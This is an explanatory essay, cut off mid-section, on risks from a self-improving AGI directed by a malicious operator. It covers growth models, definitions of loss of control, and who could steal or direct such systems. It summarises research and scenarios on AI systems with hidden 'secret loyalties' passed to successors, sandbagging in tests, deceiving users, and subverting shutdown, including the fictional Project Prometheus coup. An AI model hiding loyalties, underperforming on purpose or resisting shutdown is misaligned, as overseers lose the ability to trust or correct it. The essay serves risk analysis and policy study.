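# Self-Improving AGI Under a Malicious Operator, and Why the Ability to Shut It Down May Lag

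## The concern, its premises and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. That work includes AI research, so an AGI could help build a more capable successor, which could help build the next one. For decades people have worried that humans might accidentally lose control of such a process. A more specific worry is that an operator would run it deliberately and gain from the harm the system did, while the system's capabilities grew faster than the ability of companies and governments to notice the danger, order a shutdown and carry it out.

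Self-improvement here means AI doing the research and engineering that produces more capable AI, with the gains feeding back into that work. If each gain comes faster than the last, the process is called an intelligence explosion, but self-improvement could also continue at a steady pace or gradually stop. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its goals. Often one company is both, but a thief who runs stolen weights is only an operator, as is a customer who uses a rented model on someone else's machines.

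A malicious actor is an operator who intends serious harm or an illegitimate seizure of power, or who knowingly lets harm continue because it is profitable. The definition is based on conduct rather than character, so it includes a company director who wishes nobody ill but leaves a profitable system running after learning that it causes harm.

Shutdown means any action that stops a system from operating, such as closing an account or cutting the power to a data centre. Response time is the time between the system's first harmful action and a verified stop. Shutdown preparedness means having the detection, authority, technical means and practice to keep response time short.

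### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that it would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition treats humanity as a single party, but a machine could be entirely docile towards one person and of no help to anyone else.

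*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) deals with deliberate harm, which it distinguishes from the unintended harm studied in AI safety research. It defines malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". Its scope is limited to technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years, which excludes a self-improving AGI. Only the conclusion looks further ahead, to powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, whose effects would depend on who was giving the orders.

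Althaus and Baumann (2020) argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits often rise to power. They asked readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AGI, meaning one that faithfully pursues its controller's aims. They acknowledged that such scenarios are speculative and that there is only fairly weak evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war and extremism.

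In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes two dangers of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability. Whoever sets its goals could gain better scientific, psychological and planning abilities than any rival organisation, and use them to gather still more power. The ASI could also take control itself if self-preservation were one of its goals. Bengio thinks that governments have to address both dangers together. For instance, racing to build AGI before an adversary does might reduce one threat but increase the risk that power becomes concentrated at home or that no one can control the system.

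### The argument

Taken apart, the concern rests on four premises:

1. AI can speed up its own development.
2. A malicious actor could direct such a system, or knowingly keep one running.
3. That actor would resist or delay a shutdown.
4. Everyone else's ability to intervene grows more slowly than the danger.

If all four premises are true of the same system at the same time, that system could pass the point at which anyone but its operator can stop it in time. If any one is false, the conclusion does not follow, though some other danger may remain. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true and that they were independent. The chance of all four being true would then be about 24 per cent. But they are not independent. Fast self-improvement would make it more likely that intervention lags. However, the people best placed to hide from a shutdown may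 have too little compute to improve anything, which would make the four premises less likely to be true together.

Self-improvement matters here only if AI systems do enough of the research that better systems arrive sooner, and if the parts of the work they cannot speed up do not hold back the rest. Bengio argues that the effect could be large because, although training a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, its owner can then run many copies in parallel, equivalent to hundreds of thousands of automated workers. He reports that some experts expect the passage from AGI to ASI to take between a few months and a few years. He also says that nothing guarantees any of this, and that research obstacles could delay AGI itself by decades. Steady, fast progress would be enough for the argument, even without an intelligence explosion, if institutions moved more slowly. Without any self-improvement,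 the concern reduces to ordinary misuse of AI, with human researchers setting the pace of progress.

To direct the system, the operator must own, steal, download or rent a capable model, and the model must pursue the operator's goals despite any safeguards its developer built in. This premise depends on AI safety research going well. An operator cannot use an unreliable system for a long and complicated plan, so better methods for making AI do what its controller intends also make it more useful to a malicious one. An operator who only leaves a harmful system running does not need that reliability. If no malicious actor can get hold of such a system, the accidental dangers remain, but the people in charge will want to help prevent harm.

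An operator needs both a motive and some means to resist a shutdown. The motive might be power, money or belief. Bengio mentions groups whose stated aim is for ASI to replace humanity, and he notes that an operator could give a system the explicit goal of surviving, so that the system too would work to stay on. But many operators would give in. One who only wanted money may switch the machine off at the first credible threat of prison, and one who wants to resist may have no way to do so. Resistance also matters only if it delays the shutdown long enough to change the outcome. A week of legal argument matters if the harm takes a day, but hardly matters if it takes ten years.

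The claim that intervention may lag compares the response time, *R*, with the window, *W*, between the system's first harmful action and the point after which stopping it no longer prevents the worst harm. A shutdown succeeds if *R* < *W*. More capable systems presumably shrink *W*, and preparation shrinks *R*. The claim requires *W* to shrink faster than *R* and to start only slightly larger than *R*. If *R* starts at an hour and *W* at a year, *W* can fall for a long time before shutdown fails.

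There are some grounds for thinking that the ability to shut down such a system may lag. Bengio expects guardrails, countermeasures and treaties to arrive later than new frontier systems, a delay he calls a "speed-gap". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

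Defenders, however, also have AI. Brundage and colleagues observed that the properties that make AI attacks cheap and scalable also make defence cheap and scalable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work. If that oversight is trustworthy, the ability to intervene might keep pace with the danger. The same document includes whether it is trustworthy in its list of research questions.

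### Between misuse and loss of control

Writers on AI risk tend to sort dangers by their cause. Misuse is harm that the operator intends or knowingly accepts. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that in such cases the system may work exactly as designed, and the risk comes from human intention. They discuss self-improvement separately, under misalignment, where the system's own goals are at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert assessment of the science, likewise groups loss of control with reliability failures, apart from malicious use. A self-improving system with a malicious operator belongs in both categories, so it is easy to overlook in discussions of either.

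Existing definitions of loss of control do not fully fit an AGI that obeys a malicious operator. Somani and colleagues define it as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Suppose a general orders an AGI to paralyse every rival command network in the country, and it does exactly that. Nobody except the general can constrain the AGI, which meets the first part of the definition, but the second part is not met because the general intended everything that happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems "outside of anyone's control", which excludes this AGI because the general controls it.

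Other definitions of loss of control give different answers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions in law, policy and research and finds no consensus. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, reproduced there, lists several kinds of behaviour that would count, including that of a system which "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The general's AGI would seem to qualify if it disabled its own off switch on his orders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but does not specify which humans. The closest match to the general's case is an older military usage, also reported in the *Playbook*. In US defence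 documents, loss of control can mean that an adversary has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon.

The simplest way to fix the RAND definition is to drop the word "unintended". Loss of control then means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI system, whatever its operator intended. Under this definition, the general's AGI is a case of both misuse and loss of control, because it obeys him perfectly and nobody else can control it.

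The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Much of the expert scepticism recorded in the report concerns capability (AI will never be good enough) or detection (monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first). A malicious operator can supply the propensity by instructing the system and the opportunity by choosing where to deploy it, so only the capability still has to come from the technology.

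*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental incidents, which call for something like a circuit breaker, from adversarial ones, in which the AI system itself works against human control and the response has to escalate. When the operator is malicious, the adversary is a person with physical access to the equipment, who can remove the circuit breaker before it trips.

An obedient system may not stay obedient. If it keeps producing more capable successors, the operator has to check that each one still follows orders, which gets harder as they improve. Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people are more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions because they are more inclined to take risks. Misuse could then lead to loss of control in the strictest sense, where even the operator can no longer stop the system.

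### Four cases

How strong the concern is depends heavily on who the operator is. Four cases cover most of the ground.

| Operator | Who holds the weights | Whose compute runs the system | Who could stop it without the operator's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI project or a state | The operator's own organisation | The operator's own organisation | Staff, a board or a court, if they are willing to defy the operator |
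| Thief of weights | The developer and the thief | The thief's, or a cloud company's | The cloud company or the police, once they find the copy |
| User of an open-weight model | Anyone who has downloaded them | The user's, or a cloud company's | The cloud company or the police, one copy at a time |
| Paying customer of a hosted model | The developer or another host | The host's | The host, by closing the account |

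The head of a project or a state meets the premises most easily. Such a person already controls a capable model, the compute to improve it and the staff who would have to shut it down, and a head of state may also control the courts and the police. Bengio worries about a case of this kind, a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes power unlawfully.

A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its system that runs on someone else's machines. Brundage and colleagues thought that limits on the spread of AI code were unlikely to succeed fully if used alone, partly because well-resourced actors can obtain the code by espionage. But a thief who has the weights and wants the system to improve itself still needs enough compute to train a successor, which takes far more than running the model. The thief may have to rent that compute from a company that can cut off the supply.

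Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its users need not steal them. The risks spread internationally and irreversibly after release, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise says that such models "come with no undo button". It acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but cautions that this does not prove they are safe. Someone who downloads a model faces the same compute problem as a thief, but far more people could become operators this way.

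The concern is weakest when the operator is a paying customer, because the host holds the weights, can monitor the customer's use and can close the account in minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies frequently disable accounts that they find engaging in criminal activity, and that some vet their users beforehand. A customer cannot retrain the hosted model at will, so self-improvement would have to be indirect, with the hosted model doing research to improve a second model that the customer holds elsewhere. Once the second model can continue that work alone, closing the account no longer stops the research.

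## How fast a self-improving system could gain ability

AI research consists largely of experiments. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, codes it, tries it on a small model and decides whether the result justifies a test on a larger one. The changes that pass these tests go into the next large training run, which produces a better model. In self-improvement, the current model proposes, codes, runs and evaluates the experiments, and the better model that results does the same in the next round.

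AI does some parts of this work better than others, which limits the overall speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as reducing the compute needed to run a finished model, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only by about half, and further work on the improved process achieves almost nothing until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst of progress a "growth spurt".

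### The growth model

Several recent attempts to put numbers on the loop start from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, the growth rate g of software efficiency is

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. R is research effort (not response time, as in the previous section), and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up, and is normally at most 1 because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

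With human researchers, R grows only as fast as developers can hire. If AI does all the research, R grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A makes g proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define r without the exponents. It is 1 if doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples efficiency.

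The table gives the length of each doubling of A in months if β = 1 and the first doubling takes four months.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 | about 15 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 | about 27 |

In every row the software ends up 32 times as efficient as at the start. The rows differ by only a few months over the first two or three doublings, so an outside observer would struggle to tell them apart then, but they diverge widely later. At r = 1.2, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 31 months. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), probably nobody in the field expects this to happen literally. Something the equation leaves out would stop the process first, though perhaps only after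 a very large rise in capability.

### How large r might be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated r for the research organisation Forethought. They built on work by Eth and Davidson, who had argued that AI might bring about an intelligence explosion through better software alone. Their starting point was a measurement from computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They then made five adjustments:

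- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models;
- up to 4, for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting;
- down to 3, because the compute available for experiments would stop growing;
- down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware had offered;
- down to 1.2, because returns probably worsen as software approaches its limits.

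Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their final estimate of 1.2, which implies about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. Only the 1.4 is measured, and it comes from image recognition rather than language models. The adjustments nearly triple it and then cut the result by more than two-thirds, so a modest change of judgement at almost any step could move r below 1. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

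Knowing the correct value of r would tell us whether the doublings get shorter, but how much shorter also depends on λ. The example above exaggerates the shortening because it uses β = 1, so an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, with r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so five doublings would take almost 19 months instead of 15.

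The starting speed may matter more. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would then jump to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. They assume a recent software doubling time of three months, so an eightfold jump means a doubling roughly every eleven days. From that pace, even an r somewhat below 1 would allow many doublings before progress slowed to today's pace.

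Their simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. Both estimates count from the day AI can fully automate the research. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, make them safe or assess the legal risk, which is more likely to be true of a malicious operator than of most developers.

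### Chips, data and time

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

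Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving thinking and experiments equal weight in research effort. A hundred times as much thinking on the same chips then produces only ten times as much research effort. One of the main disagreements is whether this assumption is harsh enough. The loop keeps much of its strength if good ideas can replace many experiments, for instance by making small tests more informative, but extra thinking soon stops helping if every idea needs a large test. Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this from AI companies' past behaviour, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, though such an experiment would be expensive.

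New algorithms may also need large training runs to be of much benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If that pattern holds, a system confined to a fixed set of chips could keep inventing better algorithms without being able to use them.

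Data might run short too, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests. How much a shortage would slow AI development depends on what drove past progress. Some researchers attribute most of it to better data, while others think better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the data they have, in which case a shortage would matter less. AI systems may be able to produce some of the missing data themselves, for example by designing new training exercises.

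Each round of the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on this generation time, the interval between one system and the better one it helps to build. If a round takes three months, there are four rounds a year, however large the gain from each. Ability then cannot grow towards infinity in a finite time, because that would require rounds to keep shortening towards zero, and a long training run prevents this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists the delay before a better system makes research more productive as one of the quantities that govern the loop.

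Even if each new generation of the system took the same time to produce, ability could grow faster than any exponential if the gain per generation kept rising. Ability would then increase in ever larger jumps. This could be worse for anyone preparing to intervene than smooth growth at the same average rate, because the public and the authorities would have no system of intermediate ability to learn from.

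### What a thief could do with fewer chips

In this kind of growth model, someone who steals a laboratory's AI model and runs it on 1 per cent of the laboratory's compute has 1 per cent of the AI researchers and 1 per cent of the experiments. With λ at 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, growth is about 16 times slower rather than 100 times slower, because a smaller operation duplicates less work. If the laboratory's software doubles in efficiency every four months, the thief's first doubling takes more than five years. With a tenth of the laboratory's compute, it takes about 16 months.

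But the ratio is less reassuring if the stolen system can already do all the research. If a laboratory with such a system could double its software in eleven days, a thief with 1 per cent of the laboratory's compute would need about six months. The value of r does not depend on the number of chips, so a loop that accelerates in the laboratory would also accelerate for the thief, but much more slowly. This calculation favours the thief because it assumes that the best new algorithms also work at small scale.

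In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a small experiment in which he asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could in the environment it had. The system did so from that single instruction, and when he asked for improvements it tried many kinds, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still far weaker than the system that trained it, which Conitzer attributes to the small scale. He suggests that the importance of scale may reassure people who worry about ordinary users, but adds that companies do not face the same limit. He also notes that a key algorithmic improvement might be enough for an AI to train something more powerful than itself.

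In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose a threshold for when the danger becomes acute. AI agents would cross it if they could improve rapidly, for instance within a year, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do so with little compute and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. "Little" compute here means up to a hundred times what the leading developers use for training, an amount no ordinary thief could assemble. Clymer and colleagues call rapid improvement through software alone speculative and say that AI may never cross the threshold. They worry that if such agents were stolen, the attackers would no longer need a talented research staff.

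A company can also get more chips in ways a thief can't. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute and so better AI. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate feedback loop and think it already operates within individual companies. The head of an AI project who turns malicious starts with that loop running. A thief would have to build a similar loop from rented machines or criminal income without attracting attention.

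### What AI contributes to AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues collected the available measurements, including these from the developers Anthropic and OpenAI and from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview is a model from April 2026 in Anthropic's Claude family.

| Measurement | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from Claude, as Anthropic's own staff judge it (2026) | about 4 times | The developer, from a survey of its staff |
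| Productivity gain from AI, as technical workers judge it (2026) | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from the workers' own estimates |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times | The developer |
| AI research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers | 64 per cent, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025 | The developer |
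| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running AI for internal coding, over six months to July 2026 | up 100-fold | The developer |

All of these figures are self-reported, either by a company about its own products or by people about their own work. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI may just write more of them. OpenAI's figure measures use of AI rather than results, and a hundredfold rise is easier from a very small starting share. People also misjudge how much a tool helps them. METR measured the productivity of experienced open-source programmers instead of asking them about it, and found that AI tools from early 2025 had made them less productive. Those tools are now old, but the result is a reason to treat the fourfold figure with caution, and Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high.

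In tests of separate skills, developers report that their own models generally beat human experts who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complicated debugging. Conitzer considers success at mathematics, programming and writing papers only indirect evidence that an AI could create a significantly more capable successor on its own.

METR also estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists these estimates in *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI. They rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. This is a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every four to five months. Clark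 argues that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, which these models can now often complete.

A model that completes such tasks half the time still can't run a research programme. Someone has to divide the work into tasks, decide which are worth doing and notice the failures. Clymer and colleagues, who projected that an earlier version of the trend would reach week-long tasks by early 2027, warn that results on short tasks may not predict results on long ones, and that current tests could overestimate or underestimate how much of AI research can be automated. The doubling time for tasks is also not the doubling time for A in the growth model. Human researchers and a rapidly growing stock of chips produced most of the improvement on tasks, so the trend is not direct evidence that AI is driving it.

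### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

The test of whether r exceeds 1 assumes that AI does all the research. People still do much of it, so a gain in AI ability raises research effort by less than it would if AI did all of it. Cunningham and colleagues use a version of the test that accounts for this. They call growth self-sustaining if it would accelerate even without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

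Their data imply that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. They assume an r of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must then make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers really did become four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

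By this calculation, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but the margin is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms of all kinds improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold. Changing only that number in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably been growing much faster than threefold a year since companies began to use AI heavily for coding. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, r is now below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent. The fourfold gain is also doubtful, and it applies to people's tasks, which are only part of research. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what companies need to measure than for judging how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

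Cunningham and colleagues are more confident that the benefit per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with a low chance of acceleration, because an AI could build its successor unaided even if each new improvement were harder than the last.

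Progress is already fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the combined gain from larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements after training at more than thirtyfold a year, or about five doublings. Most of that progress came from people. Even if r never exceeded 1, a malicious head of a large developer could sustain that pace, and laws would have to keep up with it.

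The speed will also probably differ between abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think an early acceleration would be strongest in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and weaker in messier fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts slower progress where research needs expensive or slow experiments, as in drug development. Breaking into computers resembles programming in this respect, because an attack either works or fails and the AI can immediately try again. If so, the time available to stop a malicious operator would shrink first for cyberattacks, and later for plans that depend on laboratories or factories.

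## Who could direct such a system, and how they would obtain it

The organisations with the most chips and the best models could improve an AI system fastest, and their leaders already have almost everything they would need. Thieves, users of open-weight models and paying customers start with much less, but there are far more of them.

### Leaders of AI projects and states

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. This AI would be far more capable than any in 2025 and would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

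Their argument begins with the fact that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out orders and employees have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse or leak the plan, and soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. If AI can do all of this work, a leader whose AI systems are loyal only to him no longer needs anyone's cooperation. After a coup, he could replace even the allies who helped him.

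Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems obey the law, so it does not expect them to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But leaders have the authority and the incentive to push for obedience. For example, a company might build an AI system to replace its senior engineers and train it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers might ask for ethical limits as well, only for management to reply that these would slow the work. The finished system would then carry out orders that are unethical but legal. Similarly, an army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority if they conflict.

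A better rule is hard to write. A head of state has real authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the government may disagree about which orders are lawful. An AI system that refused whenever it was unsure would be of little use to an army. A human officer can check an account of events by calling a colleague or turning on the news, but an AI system might know only what its controller told it, so a false account could make an illegal order look legal.

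#### How secret loyalties work

A system openly loyal to one person would alarm other potential users. A secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, avoids this problem. A secretly loyal system would work out for itself how to advance its master's interests in situations nobody had planned for, and would otherwise behave normally. An ordinary backdoor, by contrast, makes a model respond in a fixed way to a fixed trigger.

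An executive who wanted such a system would start by ordering AI workers that openly obey him to train the next model with a hidden loyalty to him. That model would pass its tests, take over the research and build the same loyalty into its successor. Other organisations would then buy products built on these models. Changing the owner does not alter the weights, so the loyalty would survive the sale. A general might command a fleet of drones for years without learning that they would obey the executive in a crisis.

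The executive needs the obedient workers first because, as Forethought acknowledges, hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would currently take a lot of technical work, and human engineers would probably notice. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but in 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to discover. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning fairly small models from the outside mostly missed a narrow secret loyalty, but checking the training data exposed it.

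Nobody has shown that a flexible loyalty would survive many generations of new models. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing it on intact, the chance of it surviving ten handovers would be about 60 per cent. The executive would also have to check whether the loyalty had survived, without giving himself away.

#### Exclusive access

A leader may not need AI inside the army or the civil service if he alone can use the most capable systems. Forethought expects fewer companies to have such systems, and fewer people within each company to have access to them. The cost of developing a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, which excludes most competitors. The first company to automate its research might pull far ahead of the rest, or a government might merge the leading projects into one.

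Employees of an AI company can often use versions of a model that have few safeguards. As these versions become more dangerous, the company will have good reasons to restrict access to them, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Automating the research narrows access further, because human researchers no longer need the best models once AI does their work.

Outsiders may not know how capable a company's internal systems are. Companies use new models themselves for months before releasing them, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests. A few months matter much more if progress accelerates. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce roughly three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. About three years separated GPT-2, which could barely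 keep a paragraph coherent, from ChatGPT.

Such a lead would give the leader several ways to gain power. His AI systems could design weapons without any human staff who might expose the project, take over the army's existing autonomous weapons, or advise him on how to weaken courts and elections by legal means. He would not have to defeat the whole army. Some past coups needed only a few battalions to stop other forces from intervening.

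#### Project Prometheus

Forethought combines loyal workers, secret loyalties and exclusive access in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government merges the country's leading AI projects into Project Prometheus and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. The project develops a system that can improve itself, and Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

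As the systems approach superintelligence, Reeves starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn them into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders his AI workforce to do it. Each generation of AI passes this loyalty to the next. Outside testers don't detect it because no other organisation has comparable expertise. Soon the armed forces are using drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

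Reeves has no plan to seize power at the start, and each of his early decisions has an innocent explanation. Replacing the researchers looks efficient, but it removes the people best placed to refuse the later order. The AI systems are then the only check left inside the project.

The scenario also requires a good deal of luck. No rival project can examine the systems, and the armed forces buy everything from suppliers that depend on Prometheus. Producing tanks and drones requires factories and years of procurement, which gives rivals time to catch up and testers time to improve. Reeves must also be right that the systems are loyal to him. Forethought accepts that a coup could succeed at first, but that an AI with hidden goals could later seize power itself.

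Perhaps the biggest uncertainty is whether one project could pull so far ahead. By Forethought's count, four organisations developed the models that cost the most to train between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Forethought considers this increase weaker evidence than the pressures towards concentration, but those pressures have not yet put a single project in front.

A head of state lawfully commands the armed forces and the civil service but usually has no leading model and no staff able to build one. A purchase contract, emergency powers or a national project could provide both. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize presidential directives. The plan is widely known, and the press protests and officials resign, but the courts, under pressure, allow it to go ahead, and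 nobody else with the power to stop it does so.

Neither kind of leader needs more compute for self-improvement if a large project is already working for them. An executive who wanted to keep a second line of research secret could divert some of the company's chips. The staff who allocate the chips could notice, unless AI systems loyal to the executive had taken over that job too.

### Thieves of model weights

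Training a leading model takes data, compute and skilled people, but the resulting weights are files that someone can copy. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the study's lead author, calls the weights a unique culmination of many costly prerequisites and mentions an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million. A thief avoids that expense and the developer's monitoring. If the stolen copy is an internal version without safeguards, the thief has none to remove before using it.

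Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model but not the methods that produced it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. To train a successor, the thief would need to steal much of it separately or reinvent it. Some of it is easy to steal, since a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal an important idea.

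A thief who lacks the developer's know-how falls further behind over time. According to RAND, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued and the thief learned nothing new, after one year he would need 2.8 times as much compute as the developer to get the same result, and after two years eight times as much. Published research would help him keep up, as would the stolen system itself if it were good enough at AI research to rediscover the developer's methods.

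Compute is the other obstacle, because a thief with few chips could improve the system only slowly. A criminal group would have to rent more from a cloud company, which might wonder what they were for. A state that stole the weights could use its own data centres, where only foreign intelligence services would be likely to notice the work. States also have the best chance of stealing the weights. Forethought thinks major foreign adversaries will probably have insiders in each other's leading AI projects.

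In 2026, though, theft of a released model buys only a small advantage over what anyone can download free of charge.

### Users of open-weight models

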